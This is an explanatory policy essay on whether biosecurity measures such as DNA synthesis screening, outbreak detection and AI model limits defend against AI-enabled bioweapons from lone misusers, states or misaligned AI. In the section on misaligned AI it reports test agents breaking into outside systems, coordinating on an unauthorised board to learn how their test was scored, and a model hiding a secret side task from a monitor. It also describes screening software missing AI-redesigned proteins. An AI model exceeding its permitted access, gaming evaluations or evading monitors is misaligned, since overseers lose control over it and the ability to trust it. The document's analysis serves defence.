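# Biosecurity as a Defence Against AI-Enabled Bioweapons, Whoever or Whatever Uses Them

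## The claim that biosecurity pays off whatever the AI threat

Biosecurity means measures that prevent, detect or limit biological harm, whether deliberate, accidental or natural. Governments have long paid for such measures because epidemics kill people and because some states have built biological weapons. Artificial intelligence has added another reason. AI systems can now explain laboratory work, design proteins and help to plan experiments, and many researchers fear that these abilities could help someone make a weapon. A common answer is to strengthen defences now, through checks on orders for synthetic DNA, early detection of outbreaks, vaccines, masks and clean air. Supporters often add that the money will be well spent whoever, or whatever, is behind an attack, so nobody has to settle the arguments about AI first. Their case depends mostly on this last point, which conflates several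 different claims.

### What biosecurity does

Prevention keeps a dangerous pathogen inside the laboratory and away from people who would misuse it, for example by locking it in a freezer and keeping a short list of who holds a key. Detection finds an outbreak early, as when a family doctor recognises a measles rash and rings the local health office. Response limits the damage once people are ill, as when the health office phones everyone who shared the waiting room and offers them a vaccine.

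These categories overlap a little. Good ventilation in an office lowers infections before anyone has detected an outbreak, and a country's ability to respond fast may deter an attacker. Some planners therefore divide the work more finely. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) gives separate chapters to attribution and resilience. Attribution means finding out who caused an outbreak, and it can deter only where there is a culprit to deter. Resilience includes keeping industry and supply chains going through an outbreak.

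How much response is enough depends on the reproduction number, R: the average number of people whom one infected person infects. Suppose R is 3. One person infects three, those three infect nine, and the fifth round alone brings 243 new cases. Now suppose that cleaner air halves transmission. R falls to 1.5, and the outbreak still grows, only more slowly. Add masks that halve what remains and R falls to 0.75. Each round is now smaller than the last, and the outbreak dies out. Neither measure would have managed this alone. (The multiplication assumes that the two work independently, which is only roughly true of real measures.)

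A virus with an R of 0.75 in some city will die out there whether it came from a bat, a lab accident or a terrorist, because R does not depend on motive. Much of the appeal of all-purpose biosecurity rests on this fact, but the size of the harm still depends on the source. When R is below 1, each initial infection leads on average to 1/(1 − R) cases, including itself. At an R of 0.75, one infected traveller therefore leads to about four cases, and an attacker who infects a thousand people at the start leads to about four thousand. Unlike a natural virus, which can evolve but not plan, an attacker can also study the defences and try again.

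### Where an AI-enabled attack could come from

The smallest attacker is the lone misuser, an individual or small group without state backing that uses AI to help cause harm. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, fears that a rented AI system could give malicious but otherwise average people the expertise they now lack. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes his warning and adds that informed people disagree about how worried to be, since no AI-enabled attack has happened yet. Laboratory practitioners tend to be less worried. For *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of hands-on experience. They told her that biological weapons are hard to make, and that they are bad weapons because nobody can time or aim a virus.

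A state programme is a government's organised effort to develop biological weapons. The Soviet Union ran an enormous one. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) noted that the US State Department is concerned about North Korea, Iran, Russia and China, but the Center judged large-scale attacks by states unlikely in the near term because the weapons are so unwieldy. A state can already hire experts and build laboratories, so AI would probably help it more by speeding up its work than by making that work possible.

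The threat could also come from misaligned AI, meaning an AI system that pursues goals its developers did not intend. The AI would then be the attacker itself, rather than a tool used by a person or a state. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent has ever started a weapons project on its own, bought materials for one or released a pathogen. But it takes seriously the less dramatic danger that an agent with a broad research goal and weak supervision could take dangerous steps nobody asked for.

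Natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents would continue even if AI research stopped tomorrow. In *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), Steph Guerra, a biologist who leads work on AI and biotechnology at the policy research organisation RAND, gives figures of about 7 million confirmed deaths from COVID-19 and an estimated 50 to 100 million deaths in less than two years from the 1918 influenza pandemic. Laboratory leaks are not uncommon, according to a history by Chris Baraniuk in the *BMJ*, a medical journal, cited in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*.

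### Three claims that people run together

Someone who says that biosecurity is worthwhile whichever AI threat we face may mean that each measure helps somewhat against every threat. We can call this the coverage claim. It is a claim about how defences work, and it is false if even one measure does nothing, or does harm, against one of the threats.

Not every safeguard works in every scenario. *Anticipating Biological Risk*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, maps safeguards onto scenarios and reports that some apply to both deliberate misuse and legitimate research, while others apply to only one. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Guerra says that safeguards inside AI models might stop a lone actor but will not by themselves slow down a sophisticated state. They may not stop even a lone actor, because her team found it cheap and easy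 to remove the safeguards from models that anyone can download.

A defender of the coverage claim can apply it to the package as a whole and say that, for every threat, at least one measure in the package helps. This claim is much easier to satisfy but less valuable. If a package holds three equally expensive measures, and each works against a different threat and no other, two thirds of the money goes to measures that don't help against whichever threat arrives.

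The no-regret claim is that the benefits of biosecurity spending, measured in money, exceed its costs under every threat model considered, compared with not spending at all. A threat model describes an actor, its aims, its means and its route to causing harm. The claim is false if the costs are larger under even one of the threat models considered, so a measure can pass the test of coverage and fail this one. The invented figures below, in millions of dollars, describe a measure that costs $100 million.

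| If the threat is | Benefit against the attack | Net result | Net result with a further 90 from natural outbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| a lone misuser | 300 | +200 | +290 |
| a state programme | 150 | +50 | +140 |
| a misaligned AI | 20 | −80 | +10 |

The measure helps in every row, so the coverage claim holds for it. But without the benefit from natural outbreaks, it would lose money in the last row. The 90 million from ordinary disease is enough to cover that loss, though 70 million would not have been. For measures that do little against one of the attackers, the no-regret claim therefore depends largely on how much they save from ordinary disease, which has nothing to do with AI.

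Published arguments seldom claim that biosecurity spending would never be regretted, whatever the AI threat. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, comes close by recommending a "high-return, low-cost" biodefence policy, but a policy with a high average return can still lose money under one threat model. Some drawbacks also arise under every threat model, such as the risk that limits on public data and tools may slow down science, which Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) raises. Even if the spending were never regretted, that would only show it was better than doing nothing, and the same money might still achieve more elsewhere.

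The agreement claim is that people who disagree about AI can agree on biosecurity. It is false if the different camps, shown the same list of measures and prices, reject the list or each support different items. It is independent of the other two claims, because people can agree to fund a measure that wastes money or disagree about one that is an excellent investment.

The claim has some merit. In War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, a bioengineering researcher rejects both the fear of a civilisation-ending supervirus and biologists' dismissal of the danger, and argues that the cornerstone of defence against AI-enabled biological risk is the ability to counter pandemics of known viruses. People who believe in the AI threat and people who doubt it could both accept this. But the proposal assumes that present AI tools can modify existing viruses and cannot invent new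 ones from nothing, which may not remain true. On RAND's podcast, the host, Deanna Lee, described an experiment from earlier in 2026 in which AI models designed entirely new viruses, though these infect bacteria, not people.

Other evidence suggests that agreement will not come easily. Olvera observes that AI risk researchers focus on how AI could help build a weapon, while biosecurity practitioners focus on whatever most limits making one. The two groups may well rank the same measures differently. In *Possible Is Not Plausible*, Arnold and Mauroni (2026) argue that nightmare scenarios have hijacked policy on unconventional weapons, so a plan that opens with a misaligned AI and a supervirus will not win them over.

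### RAND's August 2026 strategy

Calls for a single defence against many dangers have multiplied in 2026. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, in *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority*, wants investment in disease surveillance, vaccines and drugs, attribution, model safeguards and DNA screening together. The Hoover Institution's *Biosecurity Really* covers natural pandemics, laboratory accidents and bad actors under one strategy. RAND (2026) makes the most developed case for a defence against many kinds of attacker in *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, released on 18 August with Guerra as lead author. Defence in depth means using several imperfect layers, so that an attacker that gets past one may meet another.

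The team assessed what several types of actor could do at each step before an attack, and asked where a measure would make an attack harder. The abstract, reprinted by Homeland Security News Wire, describes a strategy "deployable across a wide variety of threat scenarios". The strategy has nine measures in four groups.

| Purpose | Number | What the measures do |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict access to information and AI tools | 3 | Include safeguards for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and managed access to sensitive AI systems |
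| Restrict access to materials | 1 | Expands screening of products and customers for the biological precursors of a weapon |
| Deter | 3 | Provide early warning, attribution and rapid outbreak response |
| Detect misuse | 2 | Monitor the use of AI models in real time; share warning signs among companies, agencies and governments |

In the last row, "detection" means catching people who are preparing an attack, before any outbreak. Rapid outbreak response is listed as a deterrent because an attacker who expects a quick and effective response has less to gain. Deterrence also requires identifying the attacker. The Center for Global Security Research at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory argues in a workshop report (CGSR, 2026) that timely detection and attribution become central because most experts expect an attacker to act covertly.

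RAND argues that its package of biosecurity measures helps whatever the AI threat. Sella Nevo, who directs the centre that produced the report, calls the strategy "robust across a range of future possibilities". But RAND comes close to denying that any single measure works against every threat. Cutting off information and materials may stop a person with few resources, while a state may be immune to such controls, so against states the strategy relies on raising the costs of an attack and the odds of being caught. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes the same trade-off for ideologically driven groups, which are fairly easy to disrupt but hard to deter.

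According to ScholarPeer, the report sorts attackers into six profiles, from an individual or small group with few resources up to a state whose AI and life-science research is close to America's. RAND's release names lone individuals, well-funded groups and state programmes, but not misaligned AI. The dangers Guerra describes on the podcast are AI that helps a human acquire a weapon, helps an actor get round controls, or makes new designs possible for someone to use. In each case a person is in charge. Anyone who cites RAND for the full claim, "whoever or whatever", will need a separate argument about misaligned AI, including whether an AI system would fear being caught.

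The report also covers only events at least about ten times as bad as COVID-19, and it focuses on preventing a release, with much less on coping afterwards. It therefore offers little help in deciding how many masks to store, or what a vaccine programme is worth in a year with no attack. Several of its measures would be less effective if the United States acted alone, and the hardest would take more than four years to build.

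### The order of the judgement

An official or donor who has to put money on the claim can work through it in this order.

1. Describe the threats, because a lone misuser, a state programme and a misaligned AI differ in their aims and means.
2. Assess each measure against each threat, from DNA screening and limits on AI models to outbreak detection, medicines and physical barriers, and give misaligned AI a separate check.
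3. Add the benefit against natural pandemics, which does not depend on any view about AI.
4. Subtract the costs and the unintended harms, including those to legitimate research.
5. Combine the results under a stated decision rule, since a rule that looks at averages and a rule that looks at the worst case can favour different measures.
6. Compare the best measures with other uses of the money, above all other work on AI safety.
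7. Find allies among people who worry about misuse, misalignment or the present harms of AI, and learn which items each would support.
8. Secure an appropriation, meaning money that a legislature actually provides, because a plan without one buys nothing.

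## Describing the threats: lone misusers, state programmes and misaligned AI

"Terrorists could use AI to make a bioweapon" is too vague for an official to budget against, because it could describe a student with a chatbot or a laboratory with fifty staff. A usable threat model has to specify the actor, its aims, its means, what AI would add and by when. For example, the actor might be five people, one of them a trained microbiologist, who want mass deaths and are prepared to die. They have no state backing, can pay for a commercial AI model and some laboratory space, and might act within three years. A planner can infer that a supplier might notice the group, since it must buy materials, and that the threat of punishment would probably not deter it.

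The planner then estimates four numbers: how many such actors exist, how likely each is to try in a given year, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success would do. Their product is the expected damage per year. AI mostly raises the third number, the chance of success, and researchers call this increase "uplift". AI may also raise the second, since people who expect help are more likely to try.

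### Novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of uplift in a real laboratory. The organisers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks in a fully equipped facility. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to also use the leading large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) of mid-2025, with the safety filters off. Everyone worked alone on five tasks that together modelled building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The organisers set the goals but gave no instructions for reaching them.

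The main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks. Four people in the LLM group did (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). With five successes in the internet group, the LLM group would have needed about 13 for the difference to be statistically significant, so the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate.

Other measures were more favourable to the models. In growing cells, 68.8% of the LLM group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. The LLM group was also ahead at 21 of 22 monitored steps. When the researchers pooled all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that LLM access multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. Active Site, which ran the trial, concludes in *Does frontier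 AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that there was probably no large effect, though there were signs of a small one.

The result surprised people who had followed the written tests. OpenAI's o3 model had already beaten 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The usual explanation for the gap is tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people learn by doing and cannot easily write down. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, think that safety assessments rely too heavily on this barrier. The trial gives them some support. Researchers from RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, read the participants' chats and found that the models often gave wrong advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security News Wire. The result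 would still hold for today's models if participants mainly lacked practical skill, but it may already be out of date if bad advice was a large part of the problem.

A real novice would first have to find a laboratory, so the trial's success rates are too high as a guide to attacks. But a determined attacker could take longer than the trial's eight weeks and ask other people for help, which could make success more likely.

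Developers have since become more cautious about their own models. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the scarce experts needed to make a new one. Anthropic (2026) treats Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It also treats Haiku 5.5, its small, fast model, as having reached CB-1, so this level of ability is no longer confined to the most powerful systems.

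OpenAI's findings are similar. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that the company rated GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model for approved organisations, as "High" for biological and chemical risk, one level below "Critical". The model scored 85% on a test of risky biological knowledge, above the 80% threshold for High. OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers to estimate what the model might be able to answer if it did not refuse.

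Neither company has shown that a novice with its model could build a weapon. In discussing a related model, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident whether any model passes CB-1, and it applies the label as a precaution. OpenAI's score comes from a knowledge test, and high scores on such tests did not carry over to laboratory work in 2025. A planner can reasonably assume that novices get more uplift now than Hong and colleagues measured, but has no good basis for saying how much more.

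### People with some training

Richard Moulange, who works on AI and biosecurity policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, believes that the field has tested the wrong people. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, he argued that AI helps actors with some skill the most, because complete beginners mostly fail even with help and the strongest programmes can already do terrible things without it. Similarly, he said, AI coding tools help a software engineer far more than someone who has never written code. He suspects that companies tested mainly novices partly because undergraduates are plentiful and cheap to recruit.

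Rob Wiblin, the podcast's host, suggested picturing an S-shaped curve, with expertise along the bottom and the chance of success up the side. The curve is flat at both ends and steep in the middle, so if AI moves everybody the same distance along it, people in the middle gain the most. In an example with invented numbers, a novice's chance rises from 0.7% to 1.8%, a trained biologist's from 38% to 62%, and a state programme's from 98.2% to 99.3%.

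The novice's chance has more than doubled, while the biologist's has grown by only about two thirds, so a study that reports ratios could suggest that novices gain most. But if every success did equal damage, it would take attempts by about 22 novices to add as much expected damage as an attempt by one biologist. Moulange's argument therefore establishes where help is most effective per person, but a planner still needs some idea of how many people of each kind would make an attempt.

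The evidence for his view is suggestive. He points to Anthropic's own small trials with PhD-level biologists. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, gave them little advantage, but Opus 4.5, from late 2025, brought them close to the company's danger threshold. Hong and colleagues found no sign that biology experience changed how much the models helped with growing cells, but 84% of their participants were near-beginners, so the trial could hardly test for such an effect.

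CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported weapons development. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) describes the people behind the blocked activity, which included cyberattacks and surveillance, as bad actors. The case shows that skilled people use these models for sensitive work, but it is weaker evidence of intent, since much legitimate virology could also support a weapon.

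A few skilled or organised attackers have acted without state backing. Bruce Ivins, whom US investigators blamed for the anthrax letters of 2001, was a leading anthrax expert at a national biodefence laboratory, though nobody proved his guilt in court. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had money and members but made elementary mistakes with biological agents. Moulange thinks that AI could now help a group avoid some of those mistakes.

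### State programmes

The Soviet Union ran its biological weapons programme, Biopreparat, without AI. Moulange says that the programme very likely produced smallpox and other weapons in very large quantities, and that Soviet leaders intended to use them in a full-scale war with the United States. The Soviet Union had signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons, so signing the treaty is poor evidence that a state has no programme.

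For the present day, he relies on the US State Department's annual reports on arms control compliance. By his account, the department assesses that Russia, North Korea and Iran have pursued biological weapons in recent years. It credits China with impressive biological capabilities but does not officially assess that it has an active programme. The wording differs from country to country, so a budget paper should quote the latest report directly.

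If several states can build such weapons, the risks of retaliation and of harming their own people partly explain why they haven't used them. A reader commenting on a 2026 essay about extinction risks guessed that states have been able to afford a world-ending pathogen for decades, but that none has wanted one because the appeal of biological weapons was always cheap, deniable killing. Another replied that a state would find a contagious weapon useful only if it could treat the disease or vaccinate its own side. These comments are informal, but they point to a possibility that a threat model should include, which is that AI could in principle weaken one of the reasons for restraint by speeding up vaccine development. The Soviet case also suggests that deterrence works better against using such weapons than against making them.

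How much AI adds to a weapons programme depends on the state. In 2024 Moulange and his colleagues expected it to add little to a programme as strong as the Soviet one, which could already produce pandemic viruses. North Korea has more to gain because it is less advanced, and Moulange notes that the department's paragraph on the country has been getting longer. He is also "deeply worried" that AI could help even Russia make something worse than any known virus.

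Current models seem weak at this. Anthropic's testers found that Opus 5.5 struggled to produce new ideas and made scientific errors that non-experts failed to notice. In *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, Turner (2026) quotes two pandemic scientists who tested GPT-6.2 Astra at OpenAI's invitation and reached a similar verdict. But the shortfall may be small. In June 2026, Anthropic said that its judgement that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2 was much less clear than for earlier models, and that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

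Officials disagree about how much this matters. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen et al., 2026) reports on ten RAND exercises with 119 participants, including senior US officials. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus had escaped by accident and started a pandemic, while several states and other groups raced to get similar weapons. Participants' recommendations depended on whether they thought AI had strengthened an old threat or changed its nature, and on whether they preferred to restrict AI models or to pursue particular attackers.

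The most urgent need identified in the exercise was better biological surveillance and early warning. This is useful evidence of what officials would want in such a crisis, but the designers chose a scenario that opens with an accidental release, which favours early warning over deterrence.

### Misaligned AI

No AI agent is known to have started a weapons project, so the evidence on misaligned AI consists of scenarios, such as the fictional forecast *AI 2027*, and incidents in 2026 in which AI agents entered real computer systems without permission.

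Scenarios can reveal gaps in a plan, but not how likely the events are. This is true of both *AI 2027* and *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), which reports on four runs of an imagined crisis in which players acted as top US security officials. Moulange, who takes AI-enabled pandemics very seriously, is sceptical of the familiar story in which a superintelligence spreads a silent pathogen and then kills everyone at once. He says this is not possible now, and that nobody knows whether it ever will be.

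In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a test of their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main purpose seems to have been to find out how the test was scored. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) describes similar break-ins during badly configured tests at Anthropic.

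Both accounts concern computers, and neither describes an attempt to obtain or make anything biological. The agents caused harm while pursuing a narrow goal, so a threat model need not assume that a misaligned AI hates people. They also acted together on a large scale without a human organiser, which no lone misuser can do. But breaking into a computer takes only software, whereas a biological attack needs physical materials and a person or machine to handle them.

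After these and similar incidents, Anthropic rated the risk that its models will cause catastrophic harm through unintended behaviour as "low", up from "very low". In one of its tests of how well a model can hide, Opus 5.5 completed a secret side task unnoticed 49% of the time when the automated monitor could not read the model's reasoning. The monitor almost always caught the model when it could read that reasoning. An AI's need for secrecy and its chances of keeping a secret therefore depend heavily on what its developers can see.

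### The actors side by side

The table splits lone misusers into novices and trained people because the evidence on the two differs greatly. The entries on aims and willingness to be harmed are judgements, and readers with access to intelligence reports may want to change them.

| | Novice | Trained person or small group | State programme | Misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aims | Revenge, ideology, notoriety | The same, or the end of the world | Deterrence, advantage in war, deniable killing | Unknown; harm may be a by-product of another goal |
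| Skills | Few | Strong in one field, with gaps elsewhere | Broad, but uneven between countries | Wide knowledge, so far weak on new ideas |
| Access to laboratories | Difficult | Often through a job | Owns them | Only through people, paid services or automated equipment |
| Need for secrecy | High: suppliers and police | High: colleagues as well | High abroad, lower at home | High: developers and their monitors |
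| Willingness to harm itself | Sometimes | Sometimes | Low | Cannot be infected, but may need people to keep its hardware running |
| What AI adds | A small gain in 2025, probably larger now | Probably the largest gain per attempt | Speed, and most for weaker states | Is itself the attacker |

### Choices that distort the result

A table that covered only lone amateurs, states and AIs would leave out the trained person or small group. That omission can change which defences a government buys. Someone who works in a laboratory may already have the equipment and materials that a novice would have to order, so checks on suppliers may never apply to them. Their colleagues are better placed than suppliers to notice something wrong.

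The threats can also overlap, so it is a mistake to divide the risk among the actors in shares that add up to 100%. A misaligned AI might persuade or pay a human to do laboratory work. A state's weapon might leak, or a staff member might steal it. In a combined attack, each partner makes up for what the other lacks, but the attack also has more points of failure. If an AI depends on a human to place an order, a measure that stops the human also stops the AI. A planner who counts that measure only as a defence against lone misusers will undervalue it.

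The biggest problem is that the entries in the table go out of date. The models in the trial by Hong and colleagues are more than a year old. Moulange put the chance of an AI-enabled viral pandemic in 2026 at 1% to 2%, and thinks it could rise a lot within a few years. RAND's Sella Nevo says in Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* that nobody knows how fast AI will advance in biology or which actor will try to exploit it first. Since the hardest of RAND's proposed measures would take more than four years to build, planners have to describe the attacker they expect when the measure is ready, and should record the date they assume.

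### Whether biological risk falls as takeover risk rises

*AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) holds that biological risk is lowest in the scenarios where the risk of AI takeover is highest. In an AI takeover, misaligned AI gains lasting control over human affairs.

The argument's premise is that nobody today knows how to make a pathogen that would kill everyone. AI speeds up science in general, which brings that knowledge closer even if every model refuses to help with weapons. Only an AI that controlled everything could then remove the danger completely. The dangerous period therefore begins when AI can speed up biology and ends when a superintelligence takes charge. The longer this period lasts, the more time there is to learn how to make the superintelligence safe, but also the more time there is for someone to create a plague.

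To test this with invented numbers, suppose the chance of a biological catastrophe is 1% each year. The total risk is about 2% over two years and about 18% over twenty. Now suppose defences improve, so that the yearly chance halves every five years. The twenty-year risk drops to about 9%, which is half what it was but still higher than the two-year risk.

Two readers of the essay disputed its assumption that the yearly risk must grow. One objected that, in the essay, AI speeds up biological research but not the systems for managing it. The other proposed steering AI towards defensive work and monitoring hazards. They are right that the yearly risk depends partly on our choices, though neither showed that defence would keep pace. The reader who thinks states have long had the means disputes the essay's starting premise. If he is right, states have lacked motive more than knowledge, and faster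 science mainly extends the ability to smaller groups, some of which may want to use it.

A bigger difficulty is that the essay counts only plagues that humans cause. A misaligned AI might use a pathogen to take control, in which case the short period would carry a serious biological risk of its own. The proposed trade-off therefore holds for misusers and states but may fail for misaligned AI, the attacker that matters most in a fast takeover.

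The essay's practical conclusion, that fear of engineered plagues is a poor reason to hurry towards superintelligence, is narrower and withstands these objections better. Its reasoning is that hurrying brings the dangerous knowledge sooner and leaves less time to prepare for it. The time available also matters for a biosecurity budget, since slow projects need a long period to produce results, and only measures that are already in place, or nearly so, can help in a short one.

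## Assessing DNA synthesis screening and limits on AI models and data

Many companies that sell synthetic DNA already screen their orders, so screening is one of the few defences that could help even if the dangerous period starts soon. Laboratories often order DNA online by submitting a sequence to a company, which makes the molecule and ships it. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) argued for making screening compulsory because nobody can turn a digital design into a physical agent without the DNA.

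Later evidence mostly supports that choice. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-only tasks as novices with just the internet. Hong and colleagues found no clear gain from AI in laboratory work. If AI helps more with design than with laboratory work, it makes sense to put a check at DNA synthesis, where a design has to be turned into a molecule.

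### How a company screens an order

Synthesis screening means checking orders for synthetic DNA or RNA, and the people who place them, for signs of danger. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack describes how DNA companies like his own do this. Software compares the order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If there is a match, the company looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

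Suppose a plant scientist orders a gene that makes leaves glow. The company confirms her employer, finds nothing of concern with its screening software, and ships the DNA. Another customer orders part of a toxin gene. He may well be working on an antidote, so an employee has to find out what he wants it for and whether his institution knows about it. US government guidance, summarised in ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, also recommends that everyone involved keep records of such transfers.

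Human review is expensive. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told KPBS (2019) that an order that comes close to a match takes up a highly paid employee's time. In a hypothetical example, companies receive a million orders a year, ten of them malicious. The software catches nine of the ten but also flags 1% of the innocent orders, so reviewers have to check about 10,000 orders to find the nine malicious ones. At twenty minutes each, that takes about 3,300 hours, or two full-time jobs. If the false alarm rate rises to 3%, the work triples, and a hurried reviewer is more likely to let a malicious order through.

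The databases have limits too. CSIS counts 63 agents and toxins on the main US list, and about 150 once export-controlled items are included, but no list can contain an organism that nobody has made yet.

### What happened when researchers tested the software

*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether screening software could recognise dangerous proteins that AI had redesigned. The team created more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins and ran them through four commercial screening systems, according to heise online's *Study: Potentially dangerous AI-generated proteins are not always recognised*. Thousands of variants went undetected. The team then developed updated software, which companies put into use. Horvitz reports in *The Paraphrase Project* that updated software can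 flag proteins of concern even after such redesign.

A variant that screening misses is dangerous only if its protein still works, and a redesigned protein may not. The number of missed variants is therefore a poor measure of the danger. An official comparing suppliers should ask what share of likely functional variants each supplier's software catches, and how many legitimate orders it flags.

The update dealt with altered versions of proteins already known to be dangerous. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said that predicting which entirely new proteins would be dangerous is a harder problem.

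AI has also kept improving. Chan and colleagues report that every AI agent in one set of tests beat the median human expert on tasks that included getting past screening. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad and colleagues (2026) concede that many current screening methods may be inadequate without further updates, and that checking gene-length orders alone is no longer enough. They work for Sentinel Bio, which funds DNA screening and has long supported it, so the admission is somewhat more credible. They still expect better software to fix these weaknesses, but say they would give screening a lower priority if it stopped being robust.

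### The law in December 2026 and the gaps it leaves

Screening began as a voluntary practice. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA and private organisations started looking for ways to prevent misuse. Gammack says the system still relies largely on trusting companies to screen. A company that skips screening saves money, fills orders faster and may take customers from one that screens.

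The US government made screening a condition of federal research funding in 2024, and on 5 November 2026 the White House replaced those rules with a stricter policy. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that also works on biological threats, explains the terms in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Recipients of federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of DNA, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

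Violators of the policy can lose their funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

The policy does not cover private laboratories, companies or individuals that take no federal money. A lone misuser is unlikely to hold a federal grant, so the policy hinders him only if suppliers that serve grant-holders also choose to screen their other customers. Nothing requires them to, and a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

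Benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, are another gap. James Diggans, one of Wittmann's co-authors, points out in AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) that there is no supplier between such a machine and its user. Under the new policy, a machine may run a job only if a verified screener has authorised it. But Gronvall objects that this applies only to new machines, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of *Science* magazine's coverage. The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy back or exchange old ones. Monrad and colleagues know of nobody who works full-time on securing these machines.

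Congress could extend screening to private buyers. In January 2026, Republican Senator Tom Cotton, joined by Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741). According to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, the bill would require every company that sells synthetic DNA to US customers to screen, and would add audits as well as tests in which people pose as attackers. The House has its own bill, H.R. 10197.

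Support for mandatory screening is unusually broad. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) introduces an open letter signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, and leaders of American DNA manufacturers. But in mid-November NTI was still asking Congress to merge the two bills and pass the combined bill early in the next Congress, which opens in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, and their sponsors have to reintroduce them.

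British guidance asks suppliers to screen but does not compel them. The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act would create legal duties, but the European Parliament and the member states must adopt it first. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want American customers. That would work best if the rules covered the whole American market.

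Incomplete coverage matters because a buyer refused by one supplier can try another. Monrad and colleagues want more than 80% of suppliers to screen by 2030, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the 90% applies to the suppliers that screen, a dangerous order sent to a random company has a 72% chance of being caught (0.8 × 0.9). But a buyer who can try three companies, with no penalty for a refusal, has about a 63% chance of finding one that misses the order (1 − 0.72³). Someone who knows which companies don't screen needs only one attempt. This is why the policy's rule on reporting flagged orders is important, and why Monrad and colleagues want to stop attackers from learning which suppliers are weak.

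### Limits on AI models and biological data

Restrictions on AI come earlier, while an attacker is still planning. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, reserve its most capable version for approved users, or leave dangerous material out of its training data. These limits work best when the model stays on the developer's computers. RAND found that they are weak on downloadable models, and people disagree sharply about whether developers should release such models.

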